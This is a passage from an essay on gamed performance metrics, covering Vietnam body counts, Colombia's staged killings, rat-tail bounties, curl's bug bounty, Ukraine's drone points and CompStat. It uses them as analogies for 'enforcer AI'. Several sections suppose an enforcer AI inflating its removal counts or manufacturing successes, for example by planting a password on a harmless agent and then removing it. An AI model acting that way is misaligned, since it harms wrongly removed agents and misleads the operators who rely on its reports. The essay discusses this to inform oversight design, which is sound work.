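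Roughly 68 of the generals who answered Kinnard's survey thought the counts were often inflated. Even if everyone who didn't reply trusted the counts, the doubters would still be 39% of the generals he contacted. But the survey recorded opinions, some of them years after the events, and the answer "often inflated" doesn't show by how much or distinguish invented bodies from real ones that were mislabeled.

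A high body count could advance a commander's career or protect him from removal from command. One general wrote that "many commanders resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief." The comment appears in History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*, along with one from a general who never trusted the reports of a certain division commander.

The US Army War College's *Study on Military Professionalism* (1970) had found similar problems during the war. Westmoreland, by then the Army's chief of staff, had ordered it. The researchers analysed questionnaires from 415 officers, about 250 of whom also took part in group discussions. The sample leaned towards well-educated officers with good ratings, and the researchers did not claim it was representative. Their conclusions list the body count among the areas where reported results differed from real ones. A typical response from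 young combat officers was "Nobody out there believes the body count". Junior officers described quotas and orders to go out and count again until the number was high enough.

One major complained that a commander who honestly reported soldiers absent without leave got into trouble, while a dishonest one got promoted. This is the kind of selection Smaldino and McElreath simulated, except that here some of the competitors lie. The War College researchers did not expect the problem to correct itself, partly because the Army's future leaders would be the people who had done well under the existing rules. Senior officers also saw a smaller gap between the Army's ideals and its practice than junior officers did, although the correlation with rank was weak (−0.21). The researchers would have kept statistics, which they considered a legitimate tool if commanders did not misuse them.

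### The case that the total was roughly right

Some historians think the usual story is too simple. Daddis says it is inaccurate to claim that the Army measured its effectiveness only by counting bodies. *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* (Askonas, 2017) draws on Daddis's research to argue against the common criticisms that the count was badly wrong and that it measured the wrong thing.

Headquarters collected more than 180 metrics, according to Askonas, including measures of the security of individual hamlets, the training of South Vietnamese forces and popular opinion. But nobody knew which ones mattered most. Much of the fighting was against large, organised units, and there it was useful to know enemy losses. Westmoreland understood the limits of the count. Small infantry patrols were the most likely to inflate their figures, but the largest share of reported deaths came from artillery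 and bombing, where Askonas says the estimates were more careful. Askonas concludes from what historians now know of North Vietnamese losses that the American estimates were off by no more than 15 to 20%.

On this account, the crossover strategy failed for other reasons. American leaders badly underestimated how many deaths North Vietnam would accept. They also underestimated how far its forces could limit their losses by choosing when to fight.

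Askonas does find serious damage in the field, where superiors judged officers by the count. An officer usually held a field command for six or twelve months, too short to rebuild a district or win support for its government. The body count was the one number a commander could reliably raise before the next evaluation. Officers sent troops on unnecessary missions, counted the same dead twice and neglected the political side of the war. Askonas argues that the numbers would have remained a valuable measure if headquarters had somehow gathered them in complete secrecy.

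Other estimates of the error are larger. The Defense Department officially counted 950,765 communist troops killed from 1965 to 1974, but its own officials thought the total should be cut by 30%. The historian Christian Appy claims that commanders exaggerated body counts by 100%. The table applies each estimate to the official total, treating Askonas's figure as an overcount.

| Estimate | Implied number of enemy dead |
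|---|---|
| Askonas: 15 to 20% too high | about 790,000 to 830,000 |
| Defense Department officials: reduce by 30% | about 670,000 |
| Appy: exaggerated by 100% | about 475,000 |

These estimates may not all measure the same thing, since Appy's is about what commanders reported and Askonas's is about the total at headquarters. Vietnamese records don't settle the matter either. Vietnam's defence ministry reports 849,018 military dead, but that figure covers 1955 to 1975 and about a third of them did not die in combat. Another 300,000 or more soldiers are still missing.

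Even if Askonas is right about the total, many of the individual labels could have been wrong. Civilians counted as enemy dead can offset dead enemy soldiers whom nobody found. Similarly, the enforcer in the earlier example examines 1,000 agents and removes 60, only 20% more than the 50 real threats, but a third of those removals are mistakes.

Speedy Express also raises doubts about counts made from the air, because helicopters accounted for many, perhaps most, of the operation's reported kills, often at night. Askonas's point, however, was about artillery and bombing. Askonas presents the operation as perhaps the worst example of the body count's effects in the field.

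Askonas and the critics agree that the count did harm when superiors used it to judge the people who supplied it. This matters more for enforcer AI than the disagreement about the total, because an operator who ranks versions of an AI by their own removal logs is using a count in the same way.

### A metric can inform perfectly and reward the wrong action

Blanken and Lepore use a mathematical model to separate two functions of a metric: informing leaders about the war and giving the military a reason to act in certain ways. The model assumes the military always works hard, so the only question is what it works at.

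In their simplest example, the enemy is either weak or strong, and the military can attack directly or indirectly. A direct attack is better against a weak enemy, and an indirect attack against a strong one. The military knows which enemy it faces, but the political leaders see only the metric. They will end the war only when they are certain that the true value of the result is at least 10. The table gives the true value and the readings of three possible metrics.

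| Enemy | Attack | True value | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Direct | 20 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Weak | Indirect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong | Direct | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Strong | Indirect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the military tries only to get the highest reading. Under metric 1, it makes the right choice against both enemies, but the reading is 1 in both cases. The leaders cannot tell a value of 20 from a value of 5, so they keep fighting even after they have won.

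Metric 2 has the opposite fault. It can keep leaders perfectly informed, but it rewards the military for choosing the wrong attack every time. Against a weak enemy, the military attacks indirectly, because that scores 1 and a direct attack scores 0. Against a strong enemy, it attacks directly, because that scores 2 and an indirect attack scores 1. Leaders who understand the military's motive can therefore tell from the score whether the enemy is weak or strong, since 1 means a weak enemy and 2 means a strong one.

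Metric 3 is a compromise. If the enemy is weak, the military attacks directly and the reading is 2, so the leaders know they have won. If the enemy is strong, either attack scores 1, so the leaders learn that the enemy is strong but not which attack the military chose.

The information a metric provides depends on the readings that actually come in, but its incentives depend on how those readings would change if the military acted differently. Making a body count more accurate may therefore not improve the behavior it rewards. The same is true of an enforcer's removal log, however accurate it is.

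A metric's incentives matter only if the military cares how it scores. Blanken and Lepore argue that in the Second World War it mostly cared about winning, because conscripts could go home only after victory, so leaders could choose metrics purely for the information they provided. In Vietnam, soldiers went home after a year whether or not the war was going well, and career officers had that year to earn medals and promotions.

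Leaders who don't know which kind of military they have will be too optimistic. Let μ be the probability they give to its caring about real success. When a reading comes in, the value they expect is:

expected value = μ × (value if it cares about success) + (1 − μ) × (value if it cares about the reading)

A given body count reflects more real success if the military is trying to win than if it is chasing the count, because a military that wants to win achieves more in the same situation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the count would mean a value of 20 in the first case and 2 in the second. Leaders who think both equally likely expect 11, but if the military is chasing the count, the true value is 2. Blanken and Lepore also show that unsure leaders choose metrics that give too much weight to information and too little to incentives.

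One assumption behind the proof of over-optimism is that, for any given action, circumstances that raise the metric also raise real success. Blanken and Lepore use Vietnam to illustrate the model, which provides weaker support than a test would. Westmoreland's public confidence in November 1967 fits their result, and it also fits Askonas's view that American leaders misjudged how many losses the enemy would accept. The model leaves out false reporting, so in theory a body count could have rewarded the wrong actions and misled Washington even if every officer had told the truth.

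### When an enforcer labels its own targets

An enforcer AI that removes an agent and logs it as rogue combines the same tasks as the people in Hunt's helicopter. The hovering helicopter may also have a counterpart, if an enforcer cuts off a harmless agent's access to a file, detects its repeated attempts to get the file another way, and treats them as proof of bad intent. These are only analogies.

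The problem of optimism in the model could also apply here. An operator who isn't sure whether retraining has taught an enforcer to stop rogue agents or just to report removals will tend to read too much into a high count.

Something like the weapons check might help. An operator could look for evidence that the enforcer can't create just by applying a label, such as another system's record of a stolen password or of data leaving the network. A version with many removals and little such evidence would deserve a closer look. But the excuse for missing weapons was that guerrillas died before they could reach them, and something similar may sometimes be true of rogue agents. A good enforcer stops some of them before they do anything another system would record, so the check could count against the versions that act earliest.

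A company can log in detail what each agent did before it was removed, whereas nobody could reconstruct most of the Army's night killings from the air. But the log has to come from a source other than the enforcer, and somebody has to read it. The Army had the weapons figures and the sergeant's letters and did little with them, which is one argument for separating the enforcer from the judge.

An operator can also sometimes restore a removed agent from a saved copy and run it in isolation to see whether it misbehaves. This lets the operator discover some mistaken removals and partly reverse them. It doesn't recover the work that the removal interrupted, and an agent that behaves well in isolation may still have been dangerous in its original setting.

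Finally, software has no career to advance, although retraining it on removal counts could create a similar incentive by rewarding false reports. The people who sell or run the enforcer do have careers, and they may want high numbers to show customers or superiors. People who want high numbers enough can do worse than mislabel the dead. In Colombia, soldiers killed civilians and presented them as guerrillas killed in combat to earn rewards.

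## Rewards for kills and bounties: when successes are manufactured

Soldiers in Vietnam often killed people and then labelled them as the enemy. In Colombia in the 2000s, some soldiers planned the deception before the killing. They needed a dead guerrilla to report, so they found a civilian whom few people would look for, killed him and arranged the scene to look like combat.

Colombians call these killings *falsos positivos*, or false positives. A statistical false positive can be an honest mistake about who is a threat, but these soldiers usually knew that the victim was harmless, so "staged killings" is a clearer name.

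### Staged killings in Colombia

Álvaro Uribe became president of Colombia in August 2002 and intensified the war against the country's two largest guerrilla groups, the FARC and the ELN. *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) describes how the army soon began rewarding kills with leave, medals and promotions. One soldier told a UN investigator that a kill earned 15 days off, and that soldiers tried to earn this leave before important holidays.

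In November 2005 a secret directive added payments for killing or capturing members of illegal armed groups. The payments were meant for outside informants, but the directive did not exclude soldiers, and some soldiers received them. The number of payments for low-ranking guerrillas was unlimited. No superior had to approve an operation beforehand, and soldiers could justify a killing with intelligence gathered afterwards.

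The Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP, its Spanish initials) is a tribunal that investigates the worst crimes of the war. JEP (2025) examined a representative sample of the combat deaths that 19 army units on the Caribbean coast reported between 2002 and 2008. Of 796 deaths, 604 (76%) were illegal killings. JEP (2023) found a similar share in the department of Huila, where 192 of 264 reported deaths (73%) were killings of people who were not fighting. These findings come from charges, not trials. They also don't give an exact measure of precision, because some victims were real guerrillas or paramilitaries whom soldiers killed after they surrendered.

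On the Caribbean coast, soldiers in plain clothes or hired civilians offered unemployed men farm work, or homeless people food and drugs, and took them to a waiting platoon. One unit used money set aside for informants to pay its recruiters and buy guns. To hide this, people posing as informants, including soldiers' relatives, signed false receipts.

In Vietnam, the shortage of captured weapons had cast doubt on the body count. Colombian soldiers got around that check by planting weapons on the bodies, including guns they had seized earlier and never registered. Some of the staging was careless. Acemoglu and colleagues mention a body with its boots on the wrong feet and a gun that, according to forensic tests, had never been fired. Such clues helped only if somebody outside the unit looked for them.

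The army also spread the practice through the way it chose commanders. From 2005, according to JEP, commanders' service records in one brigade set a minimum number of kills. Later targets rose by 20% and then 10% over the previous year's results, whatever the unit's size or purpose. Superiors ranked units by kills, so units created to fight kidnapping had to compete with combat battalions. One new unit reported only illegal kills in 2006, and its "successful" officers went on to lead other young units that were expected to produce more kills. An operator who copies the enforcer with the most removals does much the same thing, and also copies whatever method produced the count.

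JEP's investigation of the coast found 24 victims in 2004, 53 in 2005, 183 in 2006 and 257 in 2007, not counting killings it had already attributed to one battalion. The practice collapsed in October 2008, around the time the press reported the abduction and murder of 22 men from Soacha, near Bogotá. Two of the brigades reported 286 kills in 2007, 138 in the first ten months of 2008 and 2 in the last two months. The guerrillas can hardly have disappeared that quickly, so the drop suggests that much of the earlier count was fake.

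### The count of victims and the tribunal's rulings

The UN's human rights office estimated that soldiers may have killed as many as 5,000 civilians in this way. In 2021 JEP put the number at 6,402 for 2002 to 2008. In April 2026 it raised the figure to 7,837, after extending the period to 1990–2016 and receiving information from new sources, according to Justice Info's *More than 7,800 Colombian civilians murdered by military*. That November it added 124 victims, for a total of 7,961, El Espectador's *JEP eleva a 7.961 las víctimas de falsos positivos* (2026) reports. Because the periods differ, the increase doesn't show how far off the 2021 figure was.

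JEP offers alternatives to prison to people who confess and make amends. In September 2025 it sentenced 12 former officers to five to eight years of reparation work over 135 deaths (ICTJ, *Colombian Court Ruling Sentences 12 Ex-Military Officers*, 2025). That ruling survived an appeal in July 2026. Retired colonel Hernán Mejía, who had denied responsibility, received the maximum sentence of 20 years in prison for 72 killings, according to Justice Info. On 13 November 2026 the tribunal gave five former soldiers restorative sentences for 35 killings in the town of Dabeiba (The Rio Times, *Colombia Peace Court Sentences 5 Ex-Soldiers*, 2026).

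Six days later JEP named ten retired generals among those most responsible for 2,702 killings between 2005 and 2008. It has called on the generals to acknowledge responsibility but has not convicted them. Radio Santa Fe's *JEP identifica a 10 generales retirados del Ejército como máximos responsables* (2026) lists the posts from which they allegedly helped the practice spread. One was the army's Inspector General's office, which should have been a check on the others.

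### A model of real and fake successes

Acemoglu and colleagues explain the killings by extending multitask theory, which the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out in 1991. In that theory, a strong reward for one measurable result can draw people's effort away from their other tasks. In the extended model, people also put some of their effort into faking the result.

An officer chooses how much good effort, a_T, to put into killing real guerrillas and how much bad effort, a_F, to put into staged killings. Leaving out chance and accidental civilian deaths, the officer's score is:

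score = a_T + α × a_F

Here α, between 0 and 1, is how well fakes pass as real. Weaker courts mean a higher α. The officer receives a fixed salary plus π × s × score, where s is the strength of the reward and π is how much the officer cares about it, for instance because a promotion is at stake. Effort has a cost:

cost = ½(c_T × a_T² + c_F × a_F²) + δ × a_T × a_F

The terms c_T and c_F set how costly each kind of effort is. If δ is positive, the two compete, so more of one makes the other harder. When both kinds of effort are worthwhile, the officer does best with:

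a_T = πs(c_F − δα) / (c_T c_F − δ²)

a_F = πs(αc_T − δ) / (c_T c_F − δ²)

The table uses the invented values πs = 1, c_T = 4, c_F = 1 and δ = 1, so real guerrillas take more effort to kill than civilians.

| How well fakes pass (α) | Good effort | Bad effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

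As fakes become easier to pass off, the score quadruples while the officer stops fighting guerrillas. A minister who saw only the last column would think the war was going better.

The full model predicts that stronger rewards increase both real and staged kills, especially among officers with more to gain. Staged kills should increase most where courts are weak, but the increase in real kills could be larger or smaller there. This helps distinguish murder from accidents, because if the civilians had died accidentally in harder fighting, areas with weak courts should also have seen more dead guerrillas. The model also predicts that officers who profit from staged kills may try to weaken the courts if the gain outweighs the extra risk to their income.

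### Colonels, generals and local courts

Acemoglu and colleagues tested the model by following 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010. Their data on killings come from a Jesuit research centre that draws on the press and reports from local clergy. The centre's count of 1,513 victims of staged killings between 1988 and 2011 is conservative.

They compared areas by the rank of the brigade commanders. The army had grown so fast that it had to put colonels in command of some brigades, a job it had previously reserved for generals. Promotion from colonel to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career, so colonels had more to gain from a high count. The team measured the weakness of courts by the share of complaints against public officials in 1995–1999 that concerned judicial staff.

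| Average deaths per municipality per year | 2000–2002 | 2003–2008 | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians presented as rebels | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.008 |
| Real rebels | 1.267 | 0.868 | 0.185 |

Staged deaths increased about ninefold while the rewards were in place, and deaths of real rebels fell. The fall is hard to interpret because the guerrillas were retreating to more remote areas at the time.

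Staged killings rose significantly more where colonels commanded a larger share of brigades and where courts were weaker. Deaths of real rebels also rose somewhat more under colonels, but not where courts were weaker. This pattern fits deliberate killing better than accidents.

These differences are modest. The estimates imply that if generals had commanded every brigade, there would have been about 6% fewer staged deaths. If every municipality had had the lowest level of judicial complaints, a measure of court quality, there would have been nearly 10% fewer. Neither change would have altered the number of real rebels killed by much more than 2%. Removing the rewards might have prevented many more staged deaths, but the comparison can't measure that because the rewards applied to the whole country.

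Acemoglu and colleagues caution that their estimates are not causal, because something else may have changed in the same places at the same time. That is less likely given that these areas were not already diverging before 2003, and that the difference between colonels and generals disappeared after 2008 even though colonels then held more commands. But the result for colonels is less robust than the one for courts. It shrinks by 30 to 50% when the analysis includes a separate trend for each municipality, and it is then statistically significant only if we assume the rewards strengthened gradually.

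The rewards don't seem to have improved security. In areas with more colonels, guerrilla and paramilitary attacks did not decline, and government attacks on armed groups became less common. The courts there also got worse. Complaints about judicial staff averaged about 7% of complaints nationally, and that share rose by an estimated 1.5 percentage points more where colonels held all the commands than where generals did. This finding is less certain because the areas already differed in 2002, although that difference disappears without outliers.

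### When the same person diagnoses and cures

Acemoglu and colleagues quote a rule from the economist Canice Prendergast: never pay for performance when the same person both diagnoses the problem and cures it. Their examples include the American retailer Sears, whose car mechanics misled the owners of intact cars into authorising repairs after the company introduced performance pay.

When there was no problem to begin with, a remedy always seems to work. A car runs well after a repair it didn't need, and a harmless farmer who is murdered doesn't go on to attack a village. Similarly, an enforcer AI that removes a harmless agent can point out that the agent caused no trouble afterwards.

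An enforcer that both flags and removes agents is in the same position as the mechanic. Microsoft's Guardian Agents can be set up this way, since they investigate an agent and may contain it themselves. Prendergast's rule is a reason not to choose or retrain such an enforcer by how many agents it removes. The rule still allows the design, which may be necessary when a rogue instance can do damage within seconds.

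The operator could also have someone else make the diagnosis, but that helps only if that person gains nothing from a high count. From 2006, the Red Cross, the UN and others sent reports of staged killings to Colombian brigade headquarters. Commanders who were under pressure to produce kills dismissed the reports as "legal warfare". A general who took command of one of these brigades in late 2007 investigated its unusually high number of kills and fired a colonel who later confessed to 57 staged killings. The brigade's reported kills fell from 181 to 60 a year, though kills were falling elsewhere too.

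An enforcer AI that can start agents, change their permissions or send them messages could manufacture successes. For example, it could leave a password where a harmless agent will pick it up, then remove the agent for having it. This risk is hypothetical, drawn by analogy from the human cases. Operators can reduce it by giving an enforcer only the power to stop agents.

### Rat tails and bug reports

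A bounty extends the reward to anyone who can produce the required proof. In *Of Rats, Rice, and Race* (2003), the historian Michael Vann describes a bounty in Hanoi under French colonial rule. In 1902, officials who feared plague offered the public a small payment for each rat's tail. They later noticed live rats without tails. People were cutting off the tails and releasing the rats to breed, and some were raising rats on the outskirts of the city. The officials ended the bounty.

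The tails were genuine, so checking for forgeries would not have helped. A tail proved that somebody had got hold of a rat, but the officials wanted fewer rats in the city. A company that paid a vendor for each rogue instance removed could have the same problem if somebody started cheap rogue agents for the vendor to catch.

In other cases people submit poor evidence and leave others to check it. The volunteers behind curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, used to pay for reports of security flaws. By 2025 they were receiving many worthless reports written with AI, and they stopped paying at the end of January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, they blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

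curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had tried other remedies first, as LWN, a news site about open-source software, reports. Stenberg required people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banning them failed because they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

Bug bounties normally pay only for confirmed flaws, so most of these reports presumably earned nothing. But a fake can still be worth sending if it costs almost nothing to make. As an invented example, suppose a report costs 10 cents to generate and one in 1,000 wins $500. The sender spends $100 for every $500 earned. If each report takes an hour to check, the volunteers spend 1,000 hours for each report they pay for. An enforcer that sends every flag to a human judge could overwhelm the judge in the same way, even if the judge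 never makes a mistake.

According to Tsai in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg also knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections. Finding the good reports, though, had become too much work. Ending the bounty removed a reason to send fakes, but it may also discourage some people who would have found real flaws.

### Ukraine's points for drone strikes

Ukraine has a reward scheme that requires much better proof. In the Army of Drones Bonus system, also called ePoints, military units earn points for killing or incapacitating Russian soldiers and for destroying equipment. They can spend the points on drones in an online government marketplace. "The more you destroy, the more you receive," the head of the agency behind it told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

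The system recorded 820,000 targets hit and 240,000 confirmed kills in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Defense Ministry rewards bonuses to drone units based on battlefield results* (2026). *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that more than 400 units have joined an updated version of the programme. If rewards for kills always produced fakes on the scale seen in Colombia, a programme this large should have many of them.

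Video probably prevents the simplest frauds. Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, so a unit can't just invent a strike. Soldiers may also have less reason to cheat, because a drone operator watching Russian positions will mostly see Russian soldiers, whereas many Colombian units were under orders to produce guerrilla kills where there were few guerrillas to find. In the terms of the model, real successes are easier to achieve and fakes are harder to pass off. Enforcer AI can have good logs too, but when rogue instances are rare, it has few real targets, as those Colombian units did.

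A reviewer may not be able to tell from a video whether a man was trying to surrender or whether a vehicle was already a wreck. A unit may also earn more points by labeling a target as a more valuable type. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that killing a drone pilot was worth 25 points, while Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine turned combat into currency* puts the figure for a soldier at about six. Footage of a body would not have exposed the staged killings in Colombia, because the deaths were real.

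Verification also can't ensure that the points reward the right things. The early scheme mainly counted kills and destroyed equipment, which could draw effort away from other work, according to multitask theory. The updated version also gives points for reconnaissance, logistics and evacuation. The commander Andriy Poltoratskyi says in *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'* that operators and even top commanders compete for points but stop competing as soon as the Russians launch an offensive. That is reassuring if true, but he takes part in the competition himself.

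High-scoring units can buy more drones, which help them score again. A unit that starts with a lucky month or an easy part of the front could therefore stay ahead of an equally skilled one. An operator who gave the top-scoring enforcer more computing power or more traffic to inspect would create the same effect.

The total of confirmed kills doesn't show how many claims the reviewers rejected or wrongly accepted, so it can't establish how well the video check works. Somebody independent would have to re-examine a random sample of accepted claims to find out. Even that would miss the strikes that never became claims, because a unit earns nothing by uploading a video of a drone that missed or hit the wrong person. Police chiefs whose careers depended on falling crime figures had a stronger motive than these units to keep failures out of the record. Operators of enforcer AI can avoid such gaps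 by recording everything the enforcer does.

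## CompStat and arrest quotas: hidden failures and easy targets

The New York City Police Department introduced CompStat, short for "compare statistics", in 1994 under Commissioner William Bratton. Analysts map the latest crimes in every precinct, and at weekly meetings the department's leaders question precinct commanders about their figures in front of colleagues. Many other forces copied the system. Eterno, Verma and Silverman (2014), in *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting*, cite a 2011 survey in which 79% of the police agencies that replied were using it.

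The meetings focus on seven "index" crimes: murder, rape, robbery, serious assault, burglary, grand larceny (theft above a set value) and car theft. A commander who learns that burglaries have doubled around one subway station can send officers there within days, which is the purpose of the system. But the figures also affect careers. An officer who retired in 2003 told Eterno and colleagues that CompStat was "the big thing for commanders keeping their positions and getting promoted".

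Moskos (2010), in *Juking the Stats*, credits CompStat with a large part in reducing crime, but points out that the police track both serious crimes, which should fall, and "productivity", which includes arrests and should rise. A commander whose crime figures have not fallen needs high productivity figures as evidence that the precinct is doing something. HuffPost (2012) described officers stopping and frisking people at a record pace while their bosses and City Hall wanted crime statistics kept low.

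An officer can therefore help the precinct by leaving a robbery out of the record, and also by stopping somebody who has done nothing.

### Turning a robbery into something else

In a 2004 article quoted in a filing in *Schoolcraft v. The City Of New York et al*, Robert Zink, the treasurer of a New York police union, explained how to fake a fall in crime. Officers could decline to file a report, record a felony as a misdemeanour, undervalue stolen goods to keep the theft below the felony threshold, or write up a series of crimes as one event. They could also make it hard for victims to report anything.

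Retired officers gave Eterno and colleagues examples of most of these. A commander might "suggest" that a burglary was only a criminal trespass. Police recorded one robbery as a theft and an assault, both misdemeanours, and some thefts as "lost property". Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer, taped his supervisors telling a whole shift not to take a robbery report unless the victim was willing to come back to the station house.

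An auditor may catch a downgraded report by noticing that the officer's account of what happened doesn't match the crime's classification, but has nothing to review if the officer never wrote a report.

### What retired officers reported

Eterno and Silverman (2010), in *NYPD's Compstat*, asked whether the system put pressure on managers and whether that pressure made the statistics less accurate. Eterno is a retired New York police captain. According to The New York Times, the researchers worked with the senior officers' union and sent 1,200 questionnaires to retired captains and more senior officers. *Compstat and Its Enemies*, a defence of the system in City Journal, reports the main result, that 157 of 309 respondents were aware of changes to crime reports. Supervisors often have good reason to correct a report, so some of the 157 may have known only of honest corrections. The department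 disputed the findings and the method.

In a second, larger survey in March 2012, Eterno and colleagues emailed 4,069 retired officers of all ranks and analysed 1,770 of the 1,962 replies. They asked whether officers personally knew of reports being changed "to make crime numbers look better than they were", and how much pressure precinct staff had been under to do various things, on a scale from 1 (least) to 10 (most).

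| Year of retirement | Knew of altered reports | Knew of five or more cases | Pressure to reduce index crime | Pressure to downgrade index crimes | Pressure to report accurately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1993 | 30% | 15% | 4.5 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| 1994–2001 | 35% | 13% | 5.5 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 2002–2012 | 56% | 28% | 6.4 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

Officers altered reports long before CompStat, and the share of officers who knew about it hardly changed in CompStat's first eight years. During those years, pressure to report accurately rose along with pressure to reduce crime. Later, the pressure for accuracy fell back while the other pressures kept growing, and a much larger share of officers knew of altered reports. CompStat may therefore have done less harm while the department also insisted on accuracy.

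The jump from 35% to 56% probably overstates the change. Eterno and colleagues told everyone who retired in or after 1994 to answer only for the years since 1994. An officer who retired in 1996 was answering for about two years and one who retired in 2012 for eighteen, so later retirees had more chances to come across an altered report. The extra years don't explain the higher pressure ratings, because a rating doesn't add up over time as those chances do. Eterno and colleagues concede that some of the "personal knowledge" may be second-hand. The survey also counts officers who knew of alterations, which gives little indication of how many reports were altered.

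Hospital records also cast doubt on the police figures. Emergency rooms in the city treated 25,181 assault cases in 1999 and 47,779 in 2006, while the police reported a substantial decline in assaults. The hospital count may have risen partly because hospitals recorded visits differently or more people sought treatment, but the gap was large enough to need explaining.

In January 2011 the police commissioner, Raymond Kelly, appointed three former federal prosecutors to examine how the department audited its figures. Their Crime Reporting Review Committee's 2013 report called the audits "robust" and "professional", according to DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013). But it concluded that misclassified reports "may have an appreciable effect on certain reported crime rates", as Morganteen (2013) reports. The department's own auditors had found an error rate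 that implied 2,312 missing grand larcenies in 2009, enough to raise that year's total by 4.6%.

The committee reviewed the auditing system but did not re-examine the crime reports. It noted that "egregious" errors persisted in some precincts even though supervisors had checked the reports, and wrote that in the worst case those supervisors were complicit.

### Zimring's check against deaths and insurance claims

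In *The City that Became Safe*, the criminologist Franklin Zimring checked New York's police figures against independent records, which should not show a fall in crime if the police had invented all of it. County health departments count homicides independently of the police. Over 19 years in which the police reported an 82% decline in murder, the yearly trends in the two counts had a correlation of 0.999. For car theft, which fell by 94% according to the police, Zimring obtained insurance claims from two industry data bureaus. In Scientific American's *How New York City Beat Crime*, he concludes that the independent records support the police figures.

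Murder and car theft are also the hardest crimes to downgrade, because police have to explain a body, and the owner of a stolen car usually wants a police report for the insurer. The check is much weaker evidence about assaults and other thefts, where most of the reported manipulation took place.

Still, downgrading could hardly explain a fall this large. Suppose a city recorded 100 crimes in the first year and 20 in the last. If the police left out a quarter of the last year's crimes, the true number was about 27, and crime still fell by 73%. If crime had not fallen at all, they would have had to leave out 80 of every 100 crimes.

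A commander at a weekly meeting has to explain much smaller changes than the long-term decline. If a precinct had 100 serious crimes last month and 103 this month, downgrading five of this month's crimes to minor offenses turns the rise into a fall. So the long-term decline can be real even if many of the monthly comparisons that decided careers were worthless. Ranking commanders by those comparisons would partly have ranked them by their willingness to downgrade crimes.

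A later article in City Journal offers a different defence. It argues that if manipulation had produced the earlier fall, the fall should have stopped after Bratton returned as commissioner in 2014 and distanced himself from some of Kelly's policies. Instead, felonies were down another 4% almost a year later. This is only modest support, because the department still did the counting and outsiders couldn't be sure how much the pressure on commanders had eased.

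### The dispute over Washington's figures

Washington, D.C., adopted parts of CompStat in 2002. In 2025 its police department suspended Michael Pulliam, a district commander, over accusations of manipulating crime data. That August, President Trump declared a crime emergency in the city, deployed the National Guard and put the police under federal control for a month. City figures showed crime falling, so their accuracy became a national political question.

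In December 2025, Republicans and Democrats on the House Oversight Committee published opposite accounts of the same eight interviews with police commanders. *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), written by Republican staff, concluded that the police chief, Pamela Smith, humiliated or removed commanders who reported bad numbers. It also concluded that she pushed for lesser charges that do not appear in the department's public daily crime report, which covers only nine kinds of felony. One commander described a shooting in which the bullet hit nobody. It counted as assault with a dangerous weapon, one of the nine, but after calls up the chain of command, a superior told the commander to record it as "endangerment with a firearm", which the public report leaves out.

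Democratic staff replied five days later in *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (House Oversight Democrats, 2025). They quoted commanders who denied any pressure to downgrade crimes, and one who said hiding them would be foolish because the chief would move officers to another district. They also pointed to emergency-room admissions and gunshot sensors, which don't depend on how an officer labels a crime. They wrote that all eight commanders said crime had fallen since 2023, including the commander with the relabelled shooting, who said of the decline, "I've lived that."

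Both things can be true, and probably were in New York. The later investigations found plenty of downgrading but did not show that it accounted for the fall.

- Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney for the city, announced that a review of nearly 6,000 reports and more than 50 interviews had found a significant number of misclassified cases, which made crime look lower than it was. According to Fox News, Pirro did not consider the conduct criminal. A leaked draft from the same office, which the Democrats cite, found only six wrongly labelled cases of endangerment with a firearm, and none that should have been assault with a dangerous weapon.
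- The department's own 554-page report found that one captain had downgraded 360 thefts to "taking property without right", which the public report omits. The Washington Times (2026) writes that the captain blamed "extreme pressure and maltreatment" at crime briefings. Pulliam had reclassified 157 offences and said that he did it for accuracy. Thirteen senior officers faced possible dismissal. Investigators did not accuse Smith, who had resigned in December, of ordering changes. She denied ever compromising her integrity for crime numbers.
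- The city's inspector general reported in July 2026 on the department's controls. This inquiry did not test whether past figures were accurate, and Newsday (2026) notes that it did not indicate fraud or intent.

The inspector general's findings are the most useful for anyone designing an enforcement record. According to the D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026), the department once had a review unit outside the patrol chain of command. Its staff compared each report's crime classification with the written account and could send the report back. The department disbanded the unit around 2013 and left the job to district commanders, whose performance was judged on the figures. Nobody tracked how often supervisors corrected reports, and some officers said that other people could change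 a report's classification without the officers' knowledge. In one case, a dispatcher questioned an instruction to record three calls under a single number, and the calls turned out to be three separate burglaries.

The department agreed in 2026 to create a review function but did not agree to let it examine how dispatchers first classify emergency calls. Comparing those calls with the final reports would be one of the few ways to find crimes that nobody wrote up.

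The 2026 figures may already reflect corrected labels. By May, killings were down 36% and robberies 26%, but recorded assaults with a dangerous weapon were up 37%. It would be odd for such assaults to rise so fast while killings fell, and officers who knew that investigators were reading their reports had good reason to stop downgrading crimes. However, these assaults may really have become more common.

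### How a target picks out the easiest cases

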